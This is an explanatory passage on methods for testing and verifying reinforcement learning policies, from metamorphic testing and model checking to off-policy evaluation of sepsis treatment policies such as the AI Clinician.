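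To build a test suite that developers can reuse, they score each case by the share of policies that fail it, or zero if all of them fail. With 15 policies, a case that 12 fail scores 0.8. They then keep the highest-scoring case in each cell of a behaviour grid. On cases from the fuzzer, this raised the failure rate among 20 other policies by roughly 5 to 17 percentage points, compared with cases chosen because a single policy failed them.

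When the hardest cases in Asterix were chosen without the grid, one of the 20 policies accounted for 91 per cent of all passes, so the suite mostly contained situations that this policy happened to handle. The grid spread the passes almost evenly across the policies. Many failures are also specific to one policy, which limits reuse of the cases. In Breakout, other policies failed only about a quarter of the cases that the original policy had failed.

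### Failing an easier version of a solved case

Metamorphic testing doesn't require the correct answer to any test. It requires a metamorphic relation, a statement of how the results of two tests must be connected. A program that adds numbers must give the same result for 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, whatever that result is. Gross and colleagues write such a relation for a program P as

$$r_i(x,y) \Rightarrow r_o(P(x),P(y))$$

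If the inputs x and y are related by $r_i$, the outputs must be related by $r_o$. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) adapts this to policies by relating states to actions. The shop's rule that a higher forecast should never reduce the order is such a relation.

Comparing a policy's outcomes on related cases can also show that a failure was avoidable. In a method that Eniser and colleagues introduced in 2022, a policy has a bug if it solves a case but fails an easier version of it. A policy that solved the harder case should have been able to solve the easier one too, provided that it really is easier.

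Gross and colleagues applied this method to Cart Pole, where the starting state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Their easier version reduces the pole's angle from the vertical. A test might proceed as follows:

1. Start with the cart at the centre and the pole at rest, leaning 8 degrees to the right. If the policy drops the pole, discard the case, because the failure might be unavoidable.
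2. If the policy keeps the pole up for the whole episode, restart with the pole leaning 4 degrees and everything else unchanged.
3. If the pole now falls, report a bug. Otherwise, try 2 degrees.

Gross and colleagues found over 100 such bugs in one policy, typically with larger or negative starting angles and positions. The policy therefore has faults near states it can handle, but the count doesn't measure how common they are, because it also depends on how many pairs the search tried.

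A smaller angle isn't always easier to recover from if the pole is already moving. In standard Cart Pole, a pole that leans 8 degrees and swings back at about 32 degrees per second comes to rest roughly upright without any push. If the tester reduces the lean to 2 degrees but keeps the speed, the pole passes the vertical at about 31 degrees per second and falls to the other side unless the policy catches it. It is safer to shrink all four state variables (cart position, cart velocity, pole angle and pole angular velocity) by the same factor. The motion is nearly linear for small angles, so pushes half as strong would recover the pole from a disturbance half as large. The policy can approximate a weaker push by alternating quickly between left and right.

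This oracle misses consistent failures. A policy that drops the pole from both 8 and 4 degrees produces no bug, so a policy that always drops it has a bug count of zero. If that policy then learns to recover from 8 degrees but not from 4, its bug count rises even though it has improved. An evaluation should therefore report the success rate alongside the bug count.

*Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) compares metamorphic and goal-based oracles on robots that follow written instructions, using 192 annotated failures to classify what each oracle detects. Goal-based oracles, which check only whether the robot completed its task, mainly caught errors in planning and reasoning. Metamorphic tests also caught poor motion and clumsy handling of objects that did not affect the final result. A substantial share of failures appeared under only one of the two oracles,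 so neither can replace the other.

### Policies with high rewards and many bugs

Checking a metamorphic relation takes at least two episodes, whereas a safety rule can be checked on one. In *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2022) call a requirement that relates k runs a k-safety property. They developed Nomos, a language for writing such properties. The tester specifies how the inputs are related, how to run the model, and what must hold between the outputs, and Nomos generates the test program.

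In Lunar Lander, lowering the ground gives the craft more time, so a policy should win at least as many games as it does over the original ground. The policy plays ten games over each ground, using the same ten random seeds for both. This is a 20-safety property because it compares the outcomes of 20 games. A second property requires that raising the ground doesn't increase the number of wins. A policy with an average reward of 175 violated both properties, with an average of 3,459 unique bugs between them.

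Some of these bugs could be due to chance. If a policy won 90 per cent of its games at either height, and the outcomes were independent, it would win fewer games over the lower ground in about 34 per cent of tests. Sharing the seeds should reduce such false alarms. But a policy may act differently over lower ground, so the same random engine deflection can come at a harmless moment in one game and a bad one in the other. Playing more games per test, or requiring a drop of several wins, would make a violation more convincing.

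In another experiment, Christakis and colleagues trained ten policies and measured their reward and number of bugs during training. For each run, they compared the version with the fewest bugs to the one with the highest reward. The table shows four of the runs that used ordinary training.

| Run | Fewest bugs | Reward of that version | Highest reward | Bugs in that version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
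| 1 | 19 | 230.8 | 232.0 | 27 |
| 3 | 20 | 257.0 | 277.3 | 32 |
| 6 | 8 | 237.4 | 243.6 | 11 |
| 8 | 17 | 15.0 | 181.7 | 24 |

In nine of the ten runs, the highest-reward version had more bugs than another version from the same run. In run 1, a version with about half a per cent less reward had 8 fewer bugs. The version with the highest reward across all ten runs, 277.3, also had the most bugs. But nobody should choose by bugs alone, because the version with the fewest bugs in run 8 could hardly land. The lowest count in a run may also be partly due to luck, so engineers should run new tests on the chosen version before relying on the difference.

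Christakis and colleagues then trained another ten policies, starting a growing share of episodes from states that had revealed bugs. The minimum number of bugs fell in eight of ten runs and the highest reward rose in nine. Many of the bugs apparently came from insufficient training and could be fixed with more practice.

### Challengers trained from test records

In differential testing, two programs receive the same input and any disagreement calls for investigation. Testing a policy this way requires a second competent policy, and training one from scratch can take weeks. He and colleagues obtain it more cheaply with a method called Delta. A two-hour search for safety failures records every state, action and reward, and an algorithm then trains a challenger from these records alone. Delta starts the policy and the challenger from the same state and reports an optimality bug if

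$$R(\tau_c) > R(\tau_p) + \delta$$

where $R(\tau_c)$ and $R(\tau_p)$ are the total rewards of the challenger and the tested policy, and δ is the smallest difference that counts.

The challenger can beat the policy whose records it learned from because it can combine parts of different episodes. If one episode begins well and ends badly, and another passes through the same intermediate state and ends well, the challenger can learn to follow the first episode's beginning with the second's ending. In a task without randomness, if the challenger wins from a start where the tested policy lost, that proves the loss was avoidable, even if the challenger is no better overall.

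Delta searches for more such starts by mutating those with high "energy", a weighted sum of three terms that measure how unfamiliar the visited states are, how far the challenger leads, and how little the two policies' paths overlap. The lead term matters most for the number of bugs found; in Acrobot, removing it cut the count from 5,450 to 2,238. But the term is exponential, $\exp(R_c - R_p)$, so even a lead of 50 in a task where returns are around 3,000 gives 5 × 10²¹. Unless the tester rescales the rewards, the search would mutate almost only the start with the largest lead.

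He and colleagues trained challengers with three algorithms. BC copies the recorded actions, BCQ stays close to them while looking for better ones, and CQL lowers its value estimates for actions that are rare in the records. The table gives each algorithm's average return and the number of bugs it found in two hours.

| Task | Tested policy's return | BC: return, bugs | BCQ: return, bugs | CQL: return, bugs |
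|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 495.7 | 497.1, 79 | 496.0, 106 | 499.8, 84 |
| Mountain Car | −129.8 | −129.0, 1,243 | −128.2, 3,752 | −126.6, 2,144 |
| Acrobot | −81.3 | −83.7, 2,900 | −84.2, 5,450 | −83.3, 4,811 |
| Hopper | 3,162 | 3,173, 1,232 | 3,204, 1,739 | 3,174, 875 |
| Walker2D | 3,926 | 3,961, 1,251 | 4,004, 1,543 | 3,997, 779 |

CQL had the highest return of the three in Cart Pole, Mountain Car and Acrobot, but BCQ found the most bugs in every task, even in Acrobot, where its return was the lowest. The differences in return are small and partly within the margin of error, but a challenger with a lower return can find more bugs. For example, a challenger might beat the policy by 1 point from 70 of 100 starts and lose by 5 points from the other 30. Its average return would be lower than the policy's, yet it would reveal 70 bugs. A challenger that wins by 10 points from 20 starts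 and ties from the rest has a higher average than the policy but reveals only 20 bugs.

A bug in this sense can also be trivial. All the experiments set δ to zero, and Mountain Car deducts one point per step, so a policy that could have reached the hilltop a single step sooner has a bug. The 3,752 bugs found in Mountain Car fall into only three or four patterns of behaviour, whereas the same analysis found about 445 patterns in Walker2D even at its coarsest setting. A tester who wants a list of faults worth fixing should set δ to a loss that matters and group similar failures before counting.

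For tasks with randomness, Delta runs each policy five times from every start and reports a bug if a statistical test gives a p-value below 0.05. With five runs each, Delta would report a bug at about 4.8 per cent of starts even if the two policies were equally good. A search over 1,000 starts would produce about 48 false bugs, which is not negligible compared with the 88 bugs that He and colleagues report for a windy version of Hopper. Rerunning each reported start with new seeds would remove most of the false bugs.

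He and colleagues also used the challengers' better episodes to retrain the tested policies. In Walker2D, the return rose by 12 per cent, and only about 6 of 252 known safety failures remained, but a fresh two-hour search found 105 failures in the retrained policy. In Mountain Car, none of the 167 known failures remained, but the fresh search found 37. Repeating the old tests therefore greatly overstates how much a repair achieved.

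If the challenger never wins, the policy may still not be near-optimal, because the challenger learned only from that policy's behaviour. An arm that always shreds batteries leaves no record of a binned battery, so the challenger's training data contains no evidence that binning is better. He and colleagues take the result as confirmation that the policy is near-optimal, which is too strong a conclusion. The comparison also uses the original reward, so if that reward was badly chosen, the comparison can't expose a policy that exploits it.

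### Computing the probability of a bad outcome

A search that finds no failure leaves open whether one exists. Model checking can settle this for a finite mathematical model of the task. Once the policy is fixed, nobody has any choices left to make, and the decision process becomes a Markov chain, a list of states with the probability of moving from each to every other. If the policy randomises, each probability is an average over its actions:

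$$P^{\pi}(s,s') = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,P(s,a,s')$$

In an invented example, a delivery robot crosses a slippery floor. Square A is directly above square B, the goal is to the right of both, and there is an open stairwell below B. Walls close the other sides. The robot moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and drifts to each side of that direction with probability 0.1. If it hits a wall, it stays where it is. The policy always moves right.

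Let a and b be the probabilities of eventually falling down the stairwell from A and B. From A, the robot reaches the goal, stays in A or drifts to B. From B, it reaches the goal, drifts to A or falls. This gives

$$a = 0.1a + 0.1b, \qquad b = 0.1a + 0.1$$

The solution is a ≈ 0.011 and b ≈ 0.101. The robot's probability of falling is therefore at most 10.2 per cent from any modelled state. The calculation uses no sampling, so its results are as exact for rarely visited squares as for often visited ones.

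The model also shows how much of this risk is avoidable. If the robot moves up from B instead, it can only reach A, drift to the goal or stay in B, so it never falls. The lowest probability of falling that any policy can achieve is therefore zero. Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, call this minimum the danger of a state. Subtracting it from the policy's probability of falling gives the avoidable part of the risk, which here is all of it. For a robot already sliding into the stairwell, both probabilities would be 1, so none of the risk would be avoidable.

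Gross and Spieker used such exact values to test language models as explainers. They asked three models questions such as which action was best in a given state and which of two states was safer, then compared the answers with the computed ones. A reasoning model passed 85 per cent of the test cases and a medium-sized one 70 per cent, while a small one did worse than random guessing. The questions were about the task rather than a particular learned policy, but a model that answers them wrongly can't reliably explain why a policy's choice was good or bad.

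An engineer describes the chain in a modelling language such as PRISM, writes the property in a formal logic, and passes both to a model checker such as Storm. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) explains this workflow and notes that Storm can limit its search to the parts of the chain that matter for the property. A neural network poses no special difficulty because the program only needs the network's action in each reachable state, as in the study of a hundred taxi policies.

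The number of states is the main obstacle. Adding a battery gauge with 100 levels to the two squares gives 200 states, and adding a pedestrian with ten possible positions gives 2,000. Twenty variables with ten values each give 10²⁰ states. Holding the policy fixed helps, because many of these states may then be unreachable, but a robot that receives raw camera images remains far beyond this approach.

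The result also depends on the model. If the real floor is more slippery and the robot drifts with probability 0.2 to each side, the risk from B rises from 10 to 21 per cent. The original calculation is still correct for the floor it modelled. It also leaves out any hazard that the engineer didn't mark as unsafe, such as blocking a fire exit.

### Extracting a tree that is easier to verify

Another approach is to replace the network with a decision tree. Each path through a tree is a short list of comparisons, such as "weight above 30 grams", so a solver can check whole regions of states at once. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, the best-known method for replacing a network with a tree.

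Like the LunarLander surrogates, a tree fitted only to the network's own episodes can fail after one wrong step. VIPER avoids this by running the tree during training. *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends the method to several agents, describes the steps. VIPER runs the latest tree, records the action the network would have taken in each state the tree reached, and adds these examples to the earlier ones. It then draws a new sample from all the examples, fits the next tree to it, and repeats. Finally, it keeps the best tree from all the rounds.

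The sample favours states where a wrong action would be costly. The weight of a state is

$$\tilde{\ell}(s) = V^{\pi^*}(s) - \min_a Q^{\pi^*}(s,a)$$

where π* is here the network being imitated, not necessarily an optimal policy. This is essentially the spread that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose clips. In the yard with one battery in 10,000 items, it raises the share of batteries in the sample from 0.01 to about 0.5 per cent, provided that the network's values are correct.

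Whether the tree can replace the network depends on the task. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that trees from VIPER and a later variant perform poorly when no tree approximates the network well. Larger trees help, but *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that VIPER can grow trees with too many nodes for people to work through by hand. A solver may still handle such a tree, but as with any surrogate, a proof about the tree doesn't apply to the network.

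### Proofs and estimates for neural networks

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes stepwise verification of single decisions from multi-step verification of whole runs. It also separates formal methods from probabilistic ones.

A stepwise proof can cover every state in a continuous range. Suppose that for battery-shaped items of x grams, a network computes h = max(0, x − 30), and its score for "bin" exceeds its score for "shred" by 0.2h − 0.5. For weights from 35 to 45 grams, h ranges from 5 to 15, so "bin" scores higher by 0.5 to 2.5. The arm therefore bins every such item in this range, including one of 41 grams that an action map might have skipped.

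Such bounds are often too wide. Suppose the lead is h₁ − h₂ + 1 and both units always equal h. The lead is then always 1, but a method that bounds each unit separately gets a range from −9 to 11, which can't show that the lead is positive. Splitting the weights into 11 equal pieces fixes this, because h varies by less than 1 within each piece, which keeps the lower bound on the lead above 0. But if ten inputs each need 11 pieces, there are about 26 billion combinations to check. A proof can fail only because the bounds are too wide, so a failed proof is not evidence that the policy violates the property.

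A multi-step proof has to track these ranges over time. In reachability analysis, a program starts with a set of possible states and computes a larger, simpler set that is certain to contain every next state, then repeats this for each step. If none of the sets touches an obstacle, no run from the starting set can hit it. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) applies this to learned planners, including a network with 756 neurons. In one example, a neural controller follows a 100-step planned path around an obstacle, and sampling was an inefficient way to find the rare unsafe runs.

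The same study tested a learned safety filter, a second network meant to correct unsafe actions, and found that it often failed to keep the vehicle safe. The study attributes this to the filter's training, which typically enforces the safety condition only at sampled states. Adding a safety component that is itself an unverified network doesn't remove the need for proof.

Networks with memory are even harder to verify because their actions depend on an internal state as well as the current observation. A full proof would have to cover every internal state the network could reach during use. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead learns an approximation of the internal states that can occur and estimates from random samples how often the policy violates a requirement. The estimate can miss violations if the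 approximation leaves out the histories that cause them.

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, combine training with statistical model checking, which uses repeated simulation to test, with a stated confidence, whether a requirement is met. Their method starts with a small region of operating conditions, improves the controller, and enlarges the region as long as the checks support it. It returns the controller and the region it has verified. They propose using the size of this region to measure a policy's quality before deployment.

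That is more informative than an average return, because it shows where the controller works. But a region can pass a statistical check even if the controller always fails in a small part of it. If the requirement is 99 per cent success and the arm shreds every battery weighing close to 41 grams, the region can still pass as long as those batteries make up less than 1 per cent of the tested conditions.

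## Treatment policies judged from hospital records

Noise tests, failure search and model checking all require running the policy, either on real equipment or in a model of the task. A hospital can't try an untested treatment policy on patients to measure survival, and no simulator of severe illness is accurate enough to replace real patients. Hospitals have records of what doctors did and how their patients fared, but the return of a new policy depends on what would have happened under treatments those patients did not receive. Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate that return from those records.

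Much of this research concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In intensive care, doctors support the circulation with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that constrict blood vessels and raise blood pressure. Too little treatment can deprive the organs of blood, while excess fluid collects in the tissues and harms them. Experts disagree about the best doses.

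### The AI Clinician

The best-known policy for these two treatments is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* in 2018. They summarised each patient's condition every four hours and grouped similar summaries into 750 clusters, which serve as the states. Each treatment has five dose levels: no dose, and four ranges that each cover a quarter of the doses doctors gave. Combining the levels of the two treatments gives 25 actions. The only reward comes at the end, and it is +100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies.

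The researchers counted how often each action led from one state to another, left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, and computed the best policy for the resulting Markov decision process. They repeated this with 500 different clusterings, kept the policy with the highest lower confidence bound on its estimated return, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to other hospitals. On those admissions, they estimated a return of 56.9 for the doctors and 84.5 for the policy. The policy would have given vasopressors 30 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent in the records, and would generally have given less fluid.

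### Importance sampling

The 84.5 comes from importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have done. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the basic estimate as

$$\hat V = \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n R_n, \qquad w_n = \prod_{t}\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

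$N$ is the number of patients and $R_n$ is the return of patient $n$. The policy under evaluation is $\pi_e$, and $\pi_b$ is the doctors' policy, which the evaluator has to estimate from the records. The weight $w_n$ measures how much more likely the patient's whole sequence of treatments would have been under $\pi_e$ than under $\pi_b$.

Suppose a patient received two treatments, and the new policy recommends both. In the states where this patient received them, doctors choose the first half the time and the second a quarter of the time. The weight is (1/0.5) × (1/0.25) = 8, so this patient represents eight patients, most of whom the doctors treated differently. If the new policy recommends only one action in each state and the doctor departed from it even once, one factor is zero, which makes the weight zero.

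Long histories therefore rarely count toward the estimate. If doctors choose the recommended action half the time at each step, only one in 8,192 histories of 13 steps matches the policy at every step. A test set of 3,855 patients would contain about half a match on average. If one patient matched and survived, the estimate would be 8,192 × 100/3,855, or more than 200, although no policy can have a return above 100.

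Gottesman and colleagues found almost as few matches in practice. They trained policies on records of 19,275 patients with sepsis and held back 3,855 for testing. On average, only 25 of these had a non-zero weight, and their stays lasted 3.7 steps instead of the usual 13. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients. The resulting estimates therefore describe mostly short, atypical stays.

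Komorowski and colleagues avoided zero weights by letting the policy take its recommended action 99 per cent of the time and spreading the remaining 1 per cent over the other 24 actions. This helps only slightly. If doctors choose the recommended action half the time, a match multiplies a history's weight by 1.98. If the doctor instead took an action that doctors choose a quarter of the time, the weight is multiplied by (0.01/24)/0.25, or about 0.0017. One disagreement therefore leaves the history with less than a thousandth of the weight it would have after a match.

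Weighted importance sampling, which Komorowski and colleagues used, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

$$\hat V_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_n w_n R_n}{\sum_n w_n}$$

This keeps the estimate between −100 and 100, but if only one patient's treatment matches the policy and that patient survives, the policy gets a perfect score. The method is also biased in small samples. In an invented example, 90 of 100 patients are mildly ill and 10 are severely ill. Doctors leave half of the mild cases untreated, but only 1 per cent of the severe ones. Nine times out of ten, the sample contains no untreated severe case, so the estimate for a policy of never treating anyone is based only on mild cases. If 2 per cent of untreated mild cases and 90 per cent of untreated severe ones die, the estimated mortality is 2 per cent, but the true figure is about 11 per cent.

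Gottesman and colleagues saw this in their data, where one weighted method appeared to rank a policy of never giving either treatment above both the doctors' policy and the learned one. They recommend always checking how many patients have a meaningful weight before trusting an estimate.

More records would reduce this problem but not the effect of confounders, which are factors that influence both the treatment and the outcome. If doctors treat patients who look sicker more aggressively, and the records don't capture how sick those patients look, aggressive treatment will seem to cause deaths. No statistical test can confirm that the records contain every confounder, so Gottesman and colleagues recommend asking doctors what information they use.

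### A value that implies no deaths

The evaluator can instead build a model of how patients' states change, as Komorowski and colleagues did for training, and calculate the policy's return in that model without using the weights. These model-based estimates vary much less between samples, but errors in the model carry over into them. In the tests by Gottesman and colleagues, the model-based value was about 70 for the learned policy and about 30 for the doctors.

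The researchers checked what such a number means in terms of deaths. If a fraction m of patients die and the average stay is T steps, the value is roughly

$$V \approx \gamma^{T}\,\bigl[100(1-m) - 100m\bigr] = 100\,\gamma^{T}(1-2m)$$

With γ = 0.95, 13 steps and the recorded mortality of 21 per cent, this gives 0.513 × 58, or about 30, which agrees with the estimate for the doctors. If nobody died, the value would be 51. The model's 70 is therefore impossible unless patients also leave earlier. Solving $100 \times 0.95^{T} = 70$ gives about 7 steps, so every patient would have to survive and leave intensive care after 28 hours instead of 52. (Gottesman and colleagues write "less than 6 time-steps", but their formula gives 7.)

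The same formula applies to the AI Clinician, which used a discount factor of 0.99. For the average stay in its training database, about 14 steps, the doctors' return of 56.9 implies a mortality of about 17 per cent, close to the 16.4 per cent recorded in the test hospitals. The policy's return of 84.5 implies a mortality of between 1 and 2 per cent. For the policy to achieve this, changing the doses of two kinds of treatment would have to prevent about nine in ten deaths, which is hard to believe.

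Doubly robust methods combine a model with importance weights to reduce random variation. Under one such method, the learned policy seemed to outperform the doctors. But the model overestimated the policy's value, and some of that error carried over into the estimate. The advantage disappeared under a weighted method that used no model.

### Why learned policies undertreat the sickest

Gottesman and colleagues noticed that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with the most severe organ failure. Doctors treat almost all of these patients aggressively, and many die anyway. If 60 per cent die, the value of aggressive treatment is about −20. The records contain almost no untreated patients, so an algorithm that starts all its estimates at zero would have little evidence that doing nothing is worse, and would prefer it.

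Restricting the available actions produced a different error. When the only decision was whether to put a patient on a ventilator, the policy did so noticeably more often than doctors. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more help, but ventilation was the only treatment it could choose. Once it could also give fluids and vasopressors, it no longer used ventilators more often than doctors did.

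The learned policies also depended heavily on arbitrary choices. The researchers grouped patients into 100 clusters and trained a policy, then repeated this four times with different random starting points for the clustering. The new policies chose the same treatment as the original only 26 per cent of the time. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14 per cent. Some of these differences may be harmless, because several doses can be about equally good. But the treatment a policy recommends often depends on how the patients happened to be clustered, and a single policy's return would not reveal this.

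A popular visual check is also unreliable. It plots mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommends. Komorowski and colleagues reported that mortality was lowest where the two doses matched, giving a U-shaped curve. Gottesman and colleagues got similar curves for a policy that picked doses at random and for one that never treated anyone.

For the policy that never treats, the difference equals the dose the patient received, so the curve shows only that sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often. The other policies' curves look similar because most dose levels are tiny compared with the largest doses. Three of the AI Clinician's designers, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, co-wrote this critique.

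### The dispute over the AI Clinician

*Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) criticizes the AI Clinician's evaluation and almost every part of its design. The AI Clinician's designers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019).

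Jeter and colleagues first pointed to the original paper's finding that giving no drugs at all scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. In reply, Komorowski and colleagues explained that the estimator effectively discards every patient who received a drug, so the no-drug policy's score comes from the healthiest patients. They argued that the same bias can't explain the AI Clinician's score, because that policy recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. This shows that the AI Clinician doesn't score well by withholding treatment, but the patients behind its score may still be unrepresentative.

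The critics also argued that importance sampling keeps the hardest cases from counting against the policy. When a very sick patient dies despite treatment, the death counts against the doctors, but it has almost no weight in the policy's estimate if the policy would have chosen a different treatment. Komorowski and colleagues answered that when the policy and the doctors disagree, the records give little evidence about which was right. That is true, but the comparison is still uneven, because the doctors' score includes all of their patients' deaths, while the policy's score largely leaves out deaths that followed treatment it would not have chosen.

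Jeter and colleagues trained such a policy to see how it behaves, using one-hour steps and data from 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. They estimated its value at about 40, compared with 15 to 20 for the doctors. Yet for one patient it recommended no treatment for hours while the mean arterial pressure, the average blood pressure over a heartbeat, was often below the usual target of 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg).

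Komorowski and colleagues called this a cherry-picked example from a different model. They added that the patient's own doctors had tolerated a pressure of 50 for more than ten hours, which suggests unusual circumstances. The objection is fair with respect to the original policy, but the example still shows that this way of training and scoring can give a high value to a policy that ignores dangerously low blood pressure.

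Jeter and colleagues also asked for evidence that the table of transitions fits the data. The designers simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy and obtained a mortality of 22.47 per cent, compared with 22.5 per cent in the records, and almost the same average length of stay. This is a useful check on the model's averages, but a model built by counting what happened under the doctors should reproduce them. The check doesn't test the model's predictions for treatments that doctors rarely gave.

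The reply also presents evidence that the policy avoids rare treatments. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5 per cent of the time. In the other 237, almost a third, they had chosen it 5 per cent of the time or less. Even at just over 5 per cent, only about one patient history in 400 would match the policy on two such decisions in a row.

The other main objections concern the design of the study.

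| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| The reward counts only survival, so the policy can't learn to keep blood pressure up. | Trials found no difference in deaths between blood-pressure targets, and improving short-term measures can worsen survival. |
| Blood pressure can fall and recover under vasopressors within four hours. The summary then shows vasopressors at normal pressure. | Four hours is "quite coarse", a compromise with the available data. |
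| Two thirds of the patients never received vasopressors, so they didn't need the policy. | Knowing when to start a treatment is one of the hardest decisions, and doctors' choices are not a gold standard. |
| A ranking of inputs for the whole policy doesn't explain any single dose. | This is correct, but the ranking was only meant to compare the policy with doctors overall. |
| Only 2.3 per cent of the second database reached the final analysis. | The designers excluded hospitals with unreliable records, using criteria fixed in advance. |
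| In the second database, giving 1.2 litres less fluid than recommended had no effect on deaths. In the first, it nearly doubled them. | The first test set was small, and it is unclear whether restricting fluids does harm. |

The designers revealed a further weakness of the U-shaped curves, which average the dose difference over a patient's whole stay. A patient who received a litre more than the policy recommended and later a litre less therefore appears to have matched it perfectly.

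The designers' answers on the reward and the choice of patients are reasonable. Their concession on the four-hour steps matters more, because the policy can't learn when to give a drug that works almost instantly if the records don't show whether the drug or the change in blood pressure came first. They agreed that the policy may have learned some wrong decisions and said it was not ready for clinical use.

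### Counting hazardous recommendations

Several of the AI Clinician's designers later worked with safety engineers to check its recommendations for specific dangers. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four hazards with doctors' help, as part of a broader safety procedure called AMLAS. These hazards are a test oracle that needs only a blood pressure, a dose and a few other measurements. Blood pressures in the table are mean arterial pressures in mmHg. Central venous pressure, measured near the heart, is a rough guide to whether a patient needs fluid.

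| Hazardous decision | Situations in the records | Doctors made this decision |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressors and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour, with pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| Highest vasopressor dose, with pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| No fluids, with pressure of 55 or less and central venous pressure of 5 or less | 661 | 356 (53.8%) |
| Highest fluid dose, with pressure of at least 75, central venous pressure of at least 15 and over 10 litres of fluid already retained | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

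Festor and colleagues counted 21,489 hazardous decisions by doctors and 20,079 by the original AI Clinician across 984,269 decision points. They then retrained the policy with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous decision, which lowered its count to 18,929, or 12 per cent fewer than the doctors.

The doctors' four counts in the table add to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the reported total. Some decisions could have been counted twice because they fall under two hazards, but such a round difference may also be an addition error. If the higher total is correct, the policies' advantage over the doctors would be somewhat larger.

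Doctors may have had good reasons for many of these decisions. Festor and colleagues found that doctors more often left low blood pressure untreated in patients with milder organ failure and less lactate in the blood, a sign that the organs are getting enough oxygen. The doctors may have judged that these patients could tolerate low blood pressure. Other untreated patients may have been dying and no longer receiving active treatment, although the researchers tried to exclude them. The comparison may therefore be unfair to the doctors, but a policy that recommends the same choice without taking such reasons into account is still making a dangerous recommendation.

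The AI Clinician made significantly fewer hazardous decisions in three of the four situations. However, the significance test treats every decision as independent, but many concern the same patient a few hours apart, which usually makes differences look more certain than they are. The counts also cover only situations that arose under doctors' treatment. Patients treated by the policy might reach low blood pressure more or less often.

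The remaining 18,929 hazards matter more than the reduction. Each depends only on recorded measurements and doses, so a simple rule that blocked these doses in these situations would remove them all. A penalty only discourages them during training. It may also fail because the policy must give all patients in a clustered state the same treatment, even if some have a pressure of 50 and others 70.

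### Values under a changed reward

Festor and colleagues also estimated the value of each policy at 99.5 for the original AI Clinician, 90 for the retrained version and 0 for the doctors. They conclude that the retraining improved safety without significantly compromising performance. These numbers can't support that conclusion on their own, because the penalties changed the reward.

The difference of 9.5 could mean that more patients would die under the retrained policy. But the value would also fall by 9.5 if survival stayed the same and the policy made an average of one penalised decision for about every three patients. Festor and colleagues expected the penalties to lower the value, but we can't tell from a single number how much of the drop came from the penalties. Calculating each policy's value under both rewards, and reporting estimated survival separately from hazards, would show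 how much worse retraining made the policy, if at all.

The doctors' value of 0 is harder to explain. If survivors still count as +100 and deaths as −100, it means that half of the patients died. But the designers' reply to Jeter and colleagues gives a mortality of 22.5 per cent, which corresponds to a value of 55, or about 48 after discounting. The penalties can't account for the difference, since Festor and colleagues say the doctors' value excludes them. With a discount factor of 0.99 and stays of about 14 steps, even a policy that saved everyone would score only about 87, not 99.5. Unless the study used a different scale or discount factor, at least two of the three estimates are wrong.

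The doctors' return is the only value an evaluator can check directly, because the records contain their patients' outcomes. Any off-policy estimation method should reproduce that return before anyone trusts its estimate for a new policy.

### Decision regions for low blood pressure

Gottesman and colleagues advised researchers to stay close to what doctors already do. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applies this advice to patients with low blood pressure. It looks for decision regions, which are groups of similar patients who received different treatments. Its policy recommends treatments only in these regions and follows usual practice everywhere else.

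They obtained 19 regions from 102,844 time points. Each region has up to four treatment choices: no treatment, fluids, vasopressors or both. The whole policy therefore fits in one figure, next to the doctors' choices.

This also makes importance sampling much more reliable. Where the policy follows usual practice, the two probabilities in the weight are equal, so their ratio is 1. If only two decisions in a 13-step history fall in these regions, and doctors chose the recommended action half the time in each, one history in four has a nonzero weight, compared with one in 8,192 if all 13 decisions did. Zhang and colleagues report effective sample sizes of 705 to 785 for their three policies, compared with 1,000 for current practice. All three had better estimated returns than the doctors, though the researchers stress that such estimates don't prove a policy effective or even safe.

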